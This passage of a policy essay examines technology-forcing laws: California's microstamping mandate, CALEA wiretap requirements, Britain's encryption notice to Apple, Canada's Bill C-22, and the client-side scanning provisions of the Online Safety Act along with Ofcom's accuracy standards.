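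Manufacturers responded by keeping new models out of California. The heads of Smith & Wesson and Ruger, two of the largest American gunmakers, told a federal court that compliance was impossible, according to Pew Pew Tactical's *Federal Review Finds Microstamping Technology Isn't Reliable*. The roster shrank from 953 pistols at certification to 496 in October 2020, by the industry's count in CalMatters' *New law sets gun control to autopilot in California* (2020). Older models dropped off, and makers could not replace them with new or improved versions.

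### Is impossibility a defence?

The National Shooting Sports Foundation, the gun industry's trade association, sued the state in 2014. It relied on an 1872 line in California's Civil Code that "the law never requires impossibilities". The trial court dismissed the case, but an appeal court ruled that the industry could present evidence of impossibility and that a judge could strike down the requirement if the evidence was good enough.

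Thirteen environmental law professors filed a brief defending the legislature's power to set standards ahead of existing technology because they saw a threat to other laws, including pollution rules, as one of them explained in Legal Planet's *Environmental Law Professors File Amicus Brief in Defense of Technology-Forcing* (2017). If a company could cancel a statute by proving that it could not yet comply, no legislature could safely set such standards.

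In *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. State of California* (2018), the California Supreme Court reversed the appeal court. Because the case had ended before any trial, the justices had to assume, as the industry claimed, that nobody could make a compliant pistol. They held that the law stood anyway, because the maxim in the Civil Code helps judges interpret statutes but does not let them invalidate one.

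Impossibility can still excuse an individual who breaks a rule, if the legislature would have wanted that. In 1931, the California Supreme Court excused an irrigation district from drainage work that would have ruined it, because the court did not believe lawmakers had intended that. The court found no similar intention in the pistol law. Legislators had made the start of the requirement depend on one certification, and after that the law left judges no room to add exceptions. Justice Chin agreed that impossibility could not void the statute but thought the majority had gone too far. He argued that the court had not explained why impossibility could never excuse non-compliance here if it sometimes does elsewhere.

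The trade association's lawyer, Larry Keane, complained that the court had misunderstood the lawsuit. He told the Star Tribune that the suit had asked only for a pause in enforcement until the technology existed. The difference matters less than it seems, because an open-ended pause would have made a firm deadline conditional on feasibility and lasted until the gunmakers themselves produced a working design.

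The court's ruling still allowed the industry to challenge the certification itself or to argue that the requirement violated the Constitution. Gun owners made the constitutional argument, and the lack of compliant pistols helped them. In 2022 the US Supreme Court ruled that gun laws must fit the country's historical tradition of regulation. The following year a federal judge, Cormac Carney, issued a preliminary injunction against the microstamping requirement and two other safety features. California had compared its law to early American rules for testing guns. Carney answered that those rules kept only defective guns off the market, while California's had for some time kept out every new model, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Federal Judge Strikes Down California Law* (2023).

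### The 2023 law and the dispute over viability

In September 2023 California removed microstamping from its handgun safety law and adopted a new, conditional requirement. According to the California Department of Justice's *Senate Bill (SB) 452 Microstamping*, dealers will have to ensure that pistols made or delivered to them from January 2028 can microstamp, but only if the department first finds that the technology is viable and that either components are available at reasonable prices or suitable pistols are readily on sale. The second finding is due by July 2027.

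In July 2025 the department found the technology viable. It has since set performance standards and opened a licensing process in which laboratories test components. It had until July 2026 to give grants or contracts to licensed producers. Cam Edwards, who writes for a gun-rights site, noted in August that the deadline had passed without an announcement and inferred that there were probably no contracts (*California Microstamping Deadline Quietly Passes. What Happens Next?*, 2026). That inference is plausible but unconfirmed.

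That month the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, reviewed the evidence in a letter to Congress without running tests of its own. Some studies had found legible codes after as many as 2,500 shots, but results varied with the gun, the shape of the pin and the ammunition. Nobody had run a large, independent blind trial, so NIST could not estimate how often the method would fail in real use. NIST also warned that an owner can file the code off or fit an unmarked pin, and the gun will still fire. CAT Outdoors' *A Sharpening Stone Defeats the Tech California Wants on Every New Pistol* gives the fullest account of the review.

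The letter concluded that there is "significant disagreement" about whether microstamping is viable, though gun-rights sites presented it as proof that microstamping does not work. The letter is also compatible with California's finding that an engraved pin can print a code on a cartridge, because NIST was asking how reliably pins do so across many guns and whether the engraving would survive an owner's attempt to remove it. The 2007 law required a code on each cartridge case, so evidence that pins can print codes would not have shown that anyone could comply with it.

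### Unable or unwilling?

There is fairly strong evidence that gunmakers could not comply with the original requirement. In a 2006 study cited by Pew Pew Tactical, a crime laboratory examiner recovered the complete code from only 54 percent of the cartridge cases tested. State lawyers described the technology as "emerging", according to the Star Tribune. Gunmakers' response to other requirements also suggests that they could not comply, because they were evidently willing to do some redesign to sell in California. The state also required new pistols to show when a round is in the chamber and to block firing when the magazine is out. By 2025 more than a dozen companies were making pistols with both features for sale there, according to California's *Appellants Supp Brief* (2025).

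But gunmakers also had little reason to try. A microstamp gives the buyer no benefit, and many customers dislike the idea of a traceable gun. NRA-ILA's *Commerce Dept. Explains Why Unconstitutional Microstamping is Also Ineffective* (2026), from the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, treats microstamping as part of a plan to disarm civilians. The first company to succeed would also have disproved the industry's argument that nobody could. A 2020 law added another deterrent by requiring the state to remove three older pistols that lacked the required features for each new one added to the roster, according to the California Senate Public Safety Committee's *SB 452 Analysis*.

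Estimates of what microstamping would cost differ too widely to be conclusive. Lizotte, the co-inventor, estimates $3 to $10 a gun in mass production, while industry representatives say prices would rise by more than $200, as CAT Outdoors reports. Both have an interest in the outcome. Everytown (2025), a gun-control group, told Massachusetts legislators that the technology was ready for immediate use and cited demonstrations at the pioneers' workshop. Such demonstrations show that a pin can make a mark, but manufacturers would need to know how thousands of pins perform in ordinary use.

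Gunmakers probably could not have met the 2007 standard, and the law gave them no reason to find out how close they could get. A pistol that printed a legible code half the time was as illegal as one that never did. The exhaust law had dealt with this problem by requiring carmakers to install the best available controls even when they missed the full limits.

### What was missing

Carmakers could buy converters from suppliers that wanted the business. Cellulosic fuel also had willing suppliers, but they could not produce it at scale. The inventors of microstamping were eager to sell it, but their only potential customers under the 2007 law were the gunmakers who opposed it.

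Carmakers who refused to develop cleaner engines also risked losing the whole American market. Gunmakers could keep selling models already on California's roster, and could sell everything they made in most other states. Their California sales suffered only gradually, as old models disappeared. Refiners faced an even weaker threat, because the annual reset removed their obligation whenever the fuel was not produced.

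California's new law fixes part of this problem. It covers newly made pistols of both old and new models, and it lets dealers and gunsmiths fit components from licensed producers, so a supplier no longer has to persuade a gunmaker to use its component. Public grants are meant to help these suppliers get started. If none of them is selling a component at a reasonable price by July 2027, the state will have little basis for its second finding, and the requirement will not take effect.

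## Police access to telephone networks and encrypted data

In October 1994, Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which required telephone companies to make their networks easy to wiretap. The Act also offered them public money, as California did much later for firms facing its microstamping mandate. Police had traditionally attached equipment to the copper wire that served a suspect's phone. Mobile phones, call forwarding and digital switches were making that method unreliable, and the FBI feared that judges would authorise wiretaps that nobody could carry out.

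### What telephone companies had to build

CALEA required a company to be able to isolate one customer's calls and let the government intercept them as they happened, "to the exclusion of any other communications" (wording reproduced in LegalFix's *Assistance capability requirements*). The company also had to supply details such as the numbers dialled, if these were reasonably available, deliver everything to a place outside its premises, and keep the customer from noticing. The law did not let police dictate how a company designed its equipment or forbid a new service because it was hard to tap.

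CALEA also had a safe harbour. Under the statute, as published by GovInfo, a company that follows an accepted industry standard "shall be found to be in compliance". Telephone companies and equipment makers write those standards, so they were the first to define what the law required in practice. But anyone who thought a standard deficient, including the FBI, could ask the industry's regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), to set the missing requirements. If the industry published no standard, companies still had to provide the capabilities.

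Under the Act, the Attorney General could pay the reasonable cost of upgrading equipment installed by 1 January 1995, and Congress authorised $500 million for this. If the government did not pay, the equipment counted as compliant until the company replaced or substantially upgraded it. Companies normally paid to make newer equipment comply, but they could ask the FCC to decide whether compliance was "reasonably achievable", a test set out in vLex's *Payment of Costs of Telecommunications Carriers to Comply With Capability Requirements*. The FCC had to weigh the difficulty and expense against public safety, privacy and the price of basic telephone service, among other things. If it found that compliance was not reasonably achievable, the government could pay the extra cost or accept the equipment as it was. Police therefore had some reason to ask only for features they thought worth the money,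 a restraint that both the exhaust limits and the pistol law lacked.

Congress required a telephone company to decrypt a customer's communication only if the company had supplied the encryption and had the information needed to undo it, according to the section on encryption published by GovInfo. Congress also exempted "information services", which included email.

### Late, but it worked

Companies were supposed to comply by October 1998, but the industry published its standard only in December 1997. The FBI wanted nine more features, such as the ability to keep listening to a conference call after the suspect had hung up. Privacy groups thought the standard already gave police too much, including the location of mobile phones. The FCC moved the deadline to June 2000 and ordered companies to add six of the nine features. In 2000 the D.C. Circuit sent four of the six back to the FCC because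 it had not properly explained its decision. In 2002 the FCC reinstated all four and gave companies until the end of June to add them, nearly four years after the original deadline.

Most of this delay came from disputes about what the law required. Engineers already knew how to copy a call, because it passed through the company's switch in a form the company could read. Once the FCC had settled the required features, manufacturers built them into their switches, and telephone companies could send a suspect's calls straight to a police listening room. In 2005 the FCC extended the duty to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect to ordinary phone numbers, but not to messaging apps. It relied on a clause in the Act (text published by GovInfo) that covers services replacing "a substantial portion of the local telephone exchange service".

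### Salt Typhoon

In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into American telephone companies and might have reached the systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. The following month the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said that hackers linked to the Chinese government had stolen customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information that police had requested under court orders.

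The hackers obtained data connected with lawful surveillance, but the two agencies did not say that the hackers had entered through the interception systems or used those systems to start their own wiretaps. The hackers also exploited ordinary weaknesses, such as routers that nobody had updated, and would probably have done serious damage even in a network with no wiretap function.

An earlier case in Greece is clearer evidence that outsiders can misuse such a function. In 2004 and 2005, intruders at Vodafone Greece secretly activated the interception software in the company's switches and tapped about 100 phones, including the prime minister's.

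To guard against some of this danger, CALEA required a telephone company employee to take part in activating each interception. After the Salt Typhoon intrusions, the FCC ruled in January 2025 that the Act also required companies to secure their networks, but it withdrew that ruling in November. CISA had meanwhile advised senior officials and politicians to use only messaging apps with end-to-end encryption.

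### Why end-to-end encryption changes the problem

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can undo the encryption, so the service that carries a message cannot read it. A typical app works roughly like this:

1. Each phone creates a pair of mathematically linked keys. It keeps the private key and sends the public key to the service, which lists it in a directory.
2. When Alice writes to Bob, her phone looks up Bob's public key and combines it with her own private key to calculate a secret. Bob's phone can calculate the same secret from his private key and her public key.
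3. Alice's phone scrambles the message with a key derived from that secret, and the service passes on the scrambled text.
4. Bob's phone unscrambles it. Many apps then change the key and delete the old one, so that someone who steals a phone's current keys can't read older messages the service may have stored.

A wiretap on the computers of an end-to-end encrypted messaging service would collect only scrambled text. To give police readable messages, the company has to change how the service works. It could have every phone send a copy of its private key to a central store. It could also use its directory of public keys to secretly add police to a conversation, as Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, suggested in 2018. The sender's phone would then encrypt each message for the police as well as for the intended recipient, and the app would have to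 hide the extra recipient. Or the company could copy messages on the phone before encryption. Some proposals to scan for child abuse material would also operate at this point.

Engineers could build any of these, but a service that keeps a way for someone else to read Alice and Bob's messages cannot promise that only Alice and Bob can read them. Telephone companies had never promised that they couldn't hear their customers' calls, so CALEA didn't create this conflict. More time and money would have produced a better wiretap, but they cannot resolve the conflict for encrypted messages.

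Police can sometimes avoid the conflict by hacking a suspect's phone or seizing it unlocked. Neither method requires the service to change anything for other users. However, hacking is expensive, works only on some phones, and often depends on security flaws that the police have to keep secret from the manufacturer.

### How four laws limit the demand

| Law | Who decides what companies must build | Feasibility | Encryption |
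|---|---|---|---|
| US: CALEA (1994) | Industry standards bodies, with the FCC filling gaps | If compliance is not reasonably achievable, the government pays or the company is excused | No duty to decrypt without the key |
| UK: Investigatory Powers Act (2016) | Home Secretary, with approval from a judicial commissioner | Home Secretary must consider feasibility and cost | Notice can require a company to remove protection it applied |
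| Australia: Assistance and Access Act (2018) | Attorney-General, with approval from the communications minister | Compliance must be practicable and technically feasible | Notice cannot require a "systemic weakness" or a new ability to decrypt |
| Canada: Bill C-22 (not yet law) | Cabinet by regulation, or a minister by order | Cabinet and minister must consider feasibility and cost | No duty to decrypt without the key or to introduce a "systemic vulnerability" |

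In Britain, the Home Secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, which orders it to build or maintain the means of carrying out warrants. The authorities still need a warrant to obtain anyone's data. Before giving a notice, the Home Secretary must consider, among other things, how many users it would affect, whether compliance is technically feasible and what it would cost. This gives companies little protection against infeasible demands, because the minister only has to take these matters into account. It gives even less protection against demands involving encryption, where compliance is nearly always feasible because a company that cannot read its users' data can usually redesign the service so that it can.

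Australia's law addresses the harm that a feasible change might do by forbidding notices that would make a company build a "systemic weakness", meaning one that affects "a whole class of technology". The definition excludes a weakness introduced selectively into technology connected with a particular person, but the ban still covers anything that creates a material risk that outsiders could reach other people's secure information.

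A notice could require an app to include the hidden-participant function but switch it on only for named suspects. The government could call each use selective. A security engineer would reply that everybody's app contains the function, so a hacker or a dishonest employee could switch it on for anyone. The wording of Australia's law supports both arguments, and because notices are secret, outsiders may never learn which one prevailed.

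### Britain's order to Apple

Apple's iCloud service stores backups, photographs and other files from customers' devices. By default, Apple holds the encryption keys to most of this material and can hand it over in response to a warrant. Advanced Data Protection (ADP), an optional setting introduced in 2022, keeps the keys only on the customer's devices, so Apple cannot read the files.

In January 2025 the Home Office gave Apple a technical capability notice that covered data protected by Advanced Data Protection (ADP), according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. The notice was secret, but leaks and court documents indicate that Apple had to be able to supply data from iCloud users anywhere in the world, and to remove electronic protection where this was "reasonably practicable". The data could include photographs and encryption keys, according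 to another court filing reported by Computer Weekly, but the notice did not authorise bulk interception.

On 21 February 2025, two weeks after the Washington Post revealed the notice, Apple stopped offering ADP to new users in Britain and said that existing users there would have to turn it off. The law barred Apple from citing the notice as its reason, and it did not do so. According to The Record, Apple said that it had "never built a backdoor or master key" to any product and never would.

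In Britain, the most visible effect of the power to demand new capabilities was Apple's withdrawal of Advanced Data Protection (ADP). This made more British data available to police, even though Apple had built nothing new. Apple can unlock the backups of customers without ADP, and those backups can include copies of their messages. Other data, including messages in transit and stored passwords, remained end-to-end encrypted. The withdrawal did not open the accounts of ADP users abroad, whom the notice apparently also covered.

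Apple challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The Home Office wanted even the existence of the case kept secret, but the tribunal refused in April 2025, in Singh and Johnson's *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025). The campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty then brought their own claim. Privacy International's *Our case against UK Government's secret surveillance orders to be heard* explains that the tribunal planned to use "assumed facts" so it could hold hearings in public without confirming any secrets. The judges would decide whether such a notice would be lawful if it existed.

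American objections changed the dispute before any such hearing. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a "back door" to Americans' data. In September the Home Office reportedly issued a new order limited to British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's claim in October because circumstances had changed, but Apple did not restore ADP in Britain. In July 2026 Apple brought a second claim, which Liberty (2026) made public the following month.

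On 19 November 2026 the tribunal ruled that the government could no longer refuse to confirm that it had given Apple a notice. The government had argued that confirmation would harm national security, but newspapers had already reported the notice based on briefings from officials. The judgment by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) lists those reports at length. According to *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), the judges found that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised the briefings.

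The notice's contents remain secret for now, and the tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful, as the Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) points out. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. One of Apple's five arguments concerns whether the power extends to interception outside Britain, and another concerns whether the government can use the power to regulate the security that a company offers its customers. If the tribunal rules that it can, a notice could in effect limit how secure a product may be.

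### Canada's Bill C-22

Canada has no equivalent of CALEA, and its government introduced Bill C-22 in March 2026 to create one. Cabinet could require "core providers" to build and maintain technical capabilities, and the public safety minister could order any electronic service provider to develop specific capabilities. Public Safety Canada (2026) says that the Intelligence Commissioner, an independent overseer, would have to approve each ministerial order in advance, and that the government "does not support the creation of backdoors". Cabinet and the minister would have to consider feasibility, cost, privacy and cybersecurity, according to the law firm Fasken (2026).

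A committee of Canada's House of Commons added two limits to *Bill C-22, An Act respecting lawful access* (2026) in June. Under the first, which follows CALEA almost word for word, a provider need not decrypt anything, or ensure that police can, unless it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. The second redefined a "systemic vulnerability", which no provider has to introduce, as a credible risk that someone without authority could access secure information. The definition excludes risks that relate only to people subject to a warrant or similar authority. The House then passed the bill after the government limited debate, according to BetaKit's *Bill C-22 passes third reading after Liberals adopt measures to limit debate*.

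These limits may not rule out the hidden-participant function. An app that adds police to a conversation doesn't decrypt anything on the company's behalf, so a minister could argue that the decryption clause does not apply. The minister could also argue that any risk falls only on people named in warrants. In *Three Fixes for Lawful Access* (2026), Michael Geist, a University of Ottawa law professor and critic of the bill, recounts telling senators that this exclusion leaves room to order providers to build access into their systems. A provider could reply that the function endangers every user, as in the Australian example, and that it breaches the decryption clause by making messages readable to police. It is uncertain which reading a court would accept.

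In November, the Senate's national security committee voted eight to five to tighten the definition, against the wishes of the bill's sponsor. The definition no longer requires the risk to be based on recognised international technical standards, and it now covers the alteration of data. But the exclusion for people under a warrant remains, according to Geist's *Doubling Down on Metadata* (2026).

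On 3 December 2026 the Senate passed the bill by 58 votes to 6. The same day, it voted 49 to 13 against an amendment from Senator Yuen Pau Woo that would have stopped the government from compelling providers to circumvent, remove or weaken any electronic protection. Senator Tony Dean argued that the amendment would erode powers police had sought for more than twenty years, and that it was unnecessary because the bill does not affect end-to-end encryption. When a colleague objected that the amendment could not be both harmful and redundant, Dean answered, "I obviously believe it can". Geist's *I Obviously Believe It Can* (2026) takes its title from that answer. The bill now returns to the House of Commons, which must decide whether to accept the Senate's changes.

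Senator Pierre Dalphond defended the decryption clause by asking why Canada should demand less of Apple, Meta and Signal than the United States does. The comparison is misleading because, as Geist notes, the US law, CALEA, covers telephone companies and excludes messaging services. Bill C-22 borrows CALEA's exemption but applies the duties to a much wider range of companies. Signal, a non-profit messaging service, has told both chambers that it would leave Canada rather than compromise its encryption.

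### What police and engineers disagree about

Police argue that a warrant is of little use if nobody can carry it out. A judge has already weighed the suspect's privacy, and police believe a company's design choices should not overrule that decision. A supporter of Bill C-22 quoted by openparliament.ca, a record of parliamentary debates, said that some providers who receive court orders are "not unwilling but unable" to comply because they never built the necessary systems, and that investigations have gone cold as a result. *Decrypting Bill C-22, Part I* (Lyn, Reardon and Nesbitt, 2026), by two legal scholars and a computer scientist, also calls the bill "long-overdue", although contentious.

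Part of the police case concerns telephone and email companies that hold readable data but have no quick way to extract it. These companies face an engineering job, as American companies did in 1994. Police demands are harder to meet when end-to-end encryption leaves the provider with no readable data. According to Geist's *Is Compromise on Encryption Possible?* (2026), Canada's federal police told a House committee in May that they wanted the bill because it would give them access to encrypted communications, and the head of Ontario's provincial police has since complained that it does too little.

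Security engineers argue that a system cannot detect whether the person using an access function has good intentions. Harold Abelson and fourteen other specialists wrote in 2015 that such functions complicate systems, which makes mistakes more likely, and that stored keys attract the most capable attackers. They also asked how a company that gave access to one government would refuse another. Nearly two dozen technology companies and industry groups made a similar case against Bill C-22, and Geist notes that they, like the police, see no workable middle ground. Research Money's *Federal Bill C-22 will facilitate cybertattacks on firms* reported that the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, doubts that a small organisation could tell whether an order would create a systemic vulnerability.

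The dispute is partly about facts. Police and ministers believe that a well-run company can confine access to authorised cases. The Greek and American intrusions are evidence against this, since telephone companies are large, experienced and regulated. But Apple has held the keys to most customers' backups for years, and no theft of them is known. No major service is known to have deployed a hidden-participant function, so nobody has shown that one would be as safe as Apple's key storage or as dangerous as critics expect.

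The harm to investigations when police lack access is also poorly measured. In 2018 the FBI admitted that it had overstated how many locked phones it could not open. It had claimed nearly 7,800 in a year, while the Washington Post reported that the true figure was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. Locked phones are a different obstacle from encrypted messages, but the error shows how unreliable an unaudited police count can be. Measuring the harm usefully would require excluding cases that police solved by other means and estimating how many suspects would move to a foreign or home-made app if police could read messages on the popular ones.

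Better data would not end the argument. Suppose an access function would help solve 500 serious crimes a year but carried a 1 percent annual chance of a breach exposing the messages of 10 million people. That averages 100,000 people exposed a year, though in most years there would be none. The family of a murder victim and a dissident in hiding could accept these numbers and still disagree about whether to build it.

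The Canadian Senate committee tried to make ministers face this choice. It voted 10 to 2 to allow only obligations that cabinet and the minister consider necessary and proportionate. Several police groups had opposed such a test, according to Geist's *No Compromise* (2026), and the government opposes it too.

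## Scanning encrypted messages for child abuse material

A warrant normally lets police read the messages of a particular suspect. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 and a regulation the European Commission proposed in 2022 would let authorities order a messaging service to search for child abuse material among all its users, including people nobody suspects. A service that can read its users' messages can do this with software that has existed for years, but end-to-end encryption prevents the service from reading them.

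### What Ofcom can order

Section 121 of the British Act lets Ofcom issue two kinds of orders, called technology notices. One requires a service to use accredited technology to find illegal content and remove or block it. The other requires a service to use its "best endeavours" to develop or source technology that meets the same standards of accuracy. Both can cover private messages if they target child abuse content, according to Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026). Notices that target terrorism content can cover only public posts. Child abuse content includes grooming and links to images as well as the images themselves.

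An order to develop technology is the closest the Act comes to a technology-forcing standard, but a company that tried every reasonable approach and failed would probably have complied, because the order only requires it to try. Ofcom must also set a reasonable period for each step, taking into account the company's size and the state of the technology, so the Act sets no fixed date like the one carmakers faced.

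Before it issues either order, Ofcom must:

1. Obtain a report from an expert it has appointed.
2. Send the company a warning notice and let it respond.
3. Conclude that the order is necessary and proportionate, after considering matters such as how common the content is on the service, how much harm it does and what the company already does about it.

Before requiring accredited technology, Ofcom must also consider the effects on free expression, privacy and journalism, and whether a less intrusive measure would achieve a significant reduction in abuse material. The Act does not require this for orders to develop technology, presumably because development alone does not scan anyone's messages.

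An order to use accredited technology can last up to three years. It applies only to a service's operation in Britain or its effect on British users, whereas the Home Office's first order to Apple reportedly covered users worldwide. But the company must make any changes to its service that the technology needs to work effectively. For an encrypted app, that could mean a redesign, although the Act's explanatory notes say such changes must be proportionate.

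### What a minister promised

While Parliament was debating the bill, WhatsApp and Signal said they would not weaken their encryption even if that meant losing their British users. On 6 September 2023, shortly before the bill passed, the junior minister Lord Parkinson told the House of Lords that Ofcom could require scanning only where it was "technically feasible" and where the technology had been accredited. Newspapers reported a retreat, but ministers denied that their policy had changed, and the text of the bill stayed the same.

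| Safeguard | Where it comes from | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| An order must be necessary and proportionate | The Act | Parliament |
| Ofcom can require a specific technology only after accreditation | The Act | Parliament |
| The content of the accuracy standards | A government document, after advice from Ofcom | The Secretary of State |
| Ofcom will consider technical feasibility | Ofcom's guidance | Ofcom |
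| Ofcom will order scanning only where technically feasible | The minister's statement | Any later government |

The Act requires measures in Ofcom's codes of practice to be technically feasible, but it does not list feasibility among the matters Ofcom must consider before issuing a technology notice. English courts may consult a minister's statement to interpret an ambiguous law, but it would be hard to find an ambiguity here that the minister's words could resolve.

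Ofcom says in its guidance that it will consider whether a company could technically do what a notice requires, "although not required to under the Act". Ofcom must have regard to this guidance but can revise it, and it has not promised never to order something infeasible.

Even a firm promise might not protect encrypted services much, because putting a scanner in an app is technically feasible. Engineers object that a scanner, like police access, defeats the purpose of the encryption.

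### How a phone could check a photograph

Client-side scanning checks content on the user's own device, before encryption or after decryption. The simplest version uses hash matching:

1. Analysts at a body such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove child abuse images from the internet, confirm that an image is illegal.
2. Software converts the image into a hash, a short code calculated from its visual pattern, and adds the code to a list.
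3. When someone is about to send a picture, the app calculates that picture's hash and compares it with the list.
4. If two hashes are close enough, the app blocks the picture, reports it or does both.

Image hashes change little when someone resizes or compresses a picture, so they can identify altered copies. The hashes that programmers use to check whether a file has changed cannot do this, because altering one pixel produces a completely different code. Since the image hashes of a picture and its altered copy may differ slightly, someone has to decide how close two hashes must be to count as a match. A looser setting catches more altered copies but also more innocent pictures.

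Hash matching cannot find an image that no analyst has seen. To find new images, a service needs a classifier, an AI model that estimates whether a picture shows abuse, and to detect grooming it needs software that analyzes conversations.

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to use hash matching on iPhones. Each phone would compare photographs with a list of hashes as it uploaded them to iCloud. The list would contain only hashes supplied by at least two child safety organisations under different governments, so that no government could add a picture on its own. Apple would be able to examine matching pictures only once an account had about 30. Its staff would then check the pictures and report real cases to the American clearing house for child abuse material. Apple said the chance of wrongly flagging an account would be less than one in a trillion per year.

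Within two weeks, researchers had extracted the hashing software from existing iPhones and created two unrelated pictures with the same hash. Apple had planned a second check on its servers to catch such false matches. Privacy groups also objected that governments would demand additions to the list. Apple postponed the plan that September and shelved it in 2022 (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*). In 2023 the company said that scanning everyone's stored data would create new openings for thieves and could lead to wider surveillance.

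Apple evidently thought it could build the system, but never switched it on, so the system's error rate in ordinary use is unknown. The plan covered stored photographs, which Apple could already read on its own servers at the time, and not encrypted messages.

### A million false alerts

Illegal images are rare among the images people send, so even an accurate scanner can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose users send a billion images and one in a million is illegal. A scanner that catches 90 percent of the illegal images will find 900 of the 1,000. If it also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the lawful images, it will produce about a million false alerts, and only about one alert in 1,100 will be correct. Reviewing every alert for 30 seconds would take more than 8,000 hours.

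The result depends heavily on the false alert rate and on whose images the service scans. These figures are also invented, and the scanner catches 90 percent of illegal images in every row.

| Images scanned | Lawful images wrongly flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion from all users, 1 in a million illegal | 1 in 1,000 | 900 | about 1 million | 0.09% |
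| 1 billion from all users, 1 in a million illegal | 1 in a billion | 900 | 1 | 99.9% |
| 1 million from suspects, 1 in 100 illegal | 1 in 1,000 | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |

Critics of scanning often use calculations like the one in the first row, which can fairly describe a classifier that looks for new images or grooming, but not hash matching. In 2022 the European Commission cited an estimate that PhotoDNA, Microsoft's widely used matching tool, makes at most one error in 50 billion. At that rate, a scan of a billion images would probably produce no false alerts. Outsiders have had little opportunity to test the estimate, but the true error rate could be many times higher and still be far below one in 1,000.

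Classifiers vary in accuracy, and a good one may wrongly flag far fewer than one lawful image in 1,000. They also make mistakes that hash matching normally avoids. In 2021 Google's software flagged photographs that a father in San Francisco had taken of his young son for a doctor. Police cleared him, but Google kept his account closed, the New York Times reported in 2022. Hash matching would not have flagged the photographs because they were not on any list.

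A service can reduce false alerts by requiring several matches before it acts, as Apple planned. At an error rate of one in 1,000, someone who uploads 1,000 innocent photographs should expect one false match, but would almost never get 30 if each error were independent. But errors may cluster, for example when a parent takes 40 similar pictures at the beach. A high threshold also misses anyone who sends only a few illegal images.

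### What child protection groups reply

A group of cryptography and security researchers argued in 2021 that client-side scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across everybody's devices. anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control negotiations* (2026), a digest of reports and official documents, presents their argument alongside the IWF's. Security engineers also worry about who controls the list of image codes used for scanning. Users cannot inspect the list because the images are illegal to possess, so they would not know if a government added a political cartoon. The engineers expect determined offenders to alter their pictures or switch to another app, leaving the scanner on everyone else's devices.

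The IWF replied in November 2025 that matching known images is effective, already in use and compatible with privacy. Scanning need not reveal anything about a picture that isn't on the list of known images, and most people never send one that is. According to Martin, supporters also say that scanning on the device is the only way to find abuse images on encrypted services. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, the GCHQ officials who proposed the hidden-participant idea, gave supporters some technical backing in 2022 when they wrote that engineers could make client-side scanning safe in many situations.

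The IWF's reply answers the objection about false alerts well, as long as the service looks only for known images. But a coalition of child rights advocates quoted by Eurochild, a network of children's organisations, wants a legal basis for detecting every form of abuse, including grooming. To do that, services would need software that makes more mistakes and analyses what people write. The IWF also does not explain who would stop a future government from extending the list, a problem engineers cannot solve with a more accurate hash.

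An app could instead block a matching picture and tell nobody. This would interfere less with privacy than reporting, because the picture would stay on the user's phone. It might satisfy a British order, since section 121 covers technology that prevents people from encountering the content. But police would learn nothing about the sender, and offenders could use the app to test altered pictures until one got through.

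### What the accuracy standards measure

Ofcom can accredit technology only against standards that the government has approved and published. In December 2024 it proposed to judge each product by an audit of the developer's evidence, with independent performance tests as a possible addition. In its final advice in May 2026, it recommended the audit alone. The government published *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September.

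Ofcom's draft, which accompanied the May advice, divides the audit into four principles:

- Technical performance covers how the developer tested the product, on what data, and whether the results are consistent.
- Fairness covers bias between groups of people and whether Ofcom and the companies likely to use the product can understand its decisions.
- Robustness covers reliability, security and resistance to people who try to fool the product.
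- Maintainability covers updates, monitoring and the handling of data.

For each question in the audit, a developer gets 5 points for robust and comprehensive evidence, 1 point for evidence with notable limitations and 0 points otherwise. Assessors convert the points into scores out of 100. A product needs at least 80 for its performance metrics, 40 for each of the other objectives and 60 for each of the four principles. It also needs an overall score of at least 60, but meeting the threshold for each principle guarantees this, because the overall score is a weighted average of the principle scores.

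The score for performance metrics measures the quality of the developer's evidence, so a score of 80 does not mean the product is right 80 percent of the time. If there were five questions, a developer with excellent evidence on four and none on the fifth would score 80. The developer must evaluate the false positive rate, which is the share of lawful items the product wrongly flags, and must show that the product can detect the content and suits its intended setting. But the draft sets no maximum false positive rate and no minimum share of illegal content that the product must catch.

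There is a reasonable case for leaving out a fixed error rate. A rate of one in 1,000 might be acceptable for scanning suspects' images but useless for scanning everyone's, and Ofcom must consider the particular service before issuing an order. An independent test would also require a large collection of abuse images, which very few organisations can lawfully hold.

Even so, the standards resemble a process standard more than their title suggests. The assessors can reject weak results, but they will rely on tests that the developer designed and ran. The draft lets assessors leave out some questions if the developer has a valid reason for having no evidence, such as never having had access to the data. The objectives covered by this exception include comparing the product's decisions with expert human judgement.

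### No known orders

Martin reports that Ofcom had not announced any accredited product by 16 November 2026. No technology notice is publicly known. One blog claimed that Ofcom had issued notices in spring 2026, but both kinds of notice depend on accuracy standards that the government did not publish until September.

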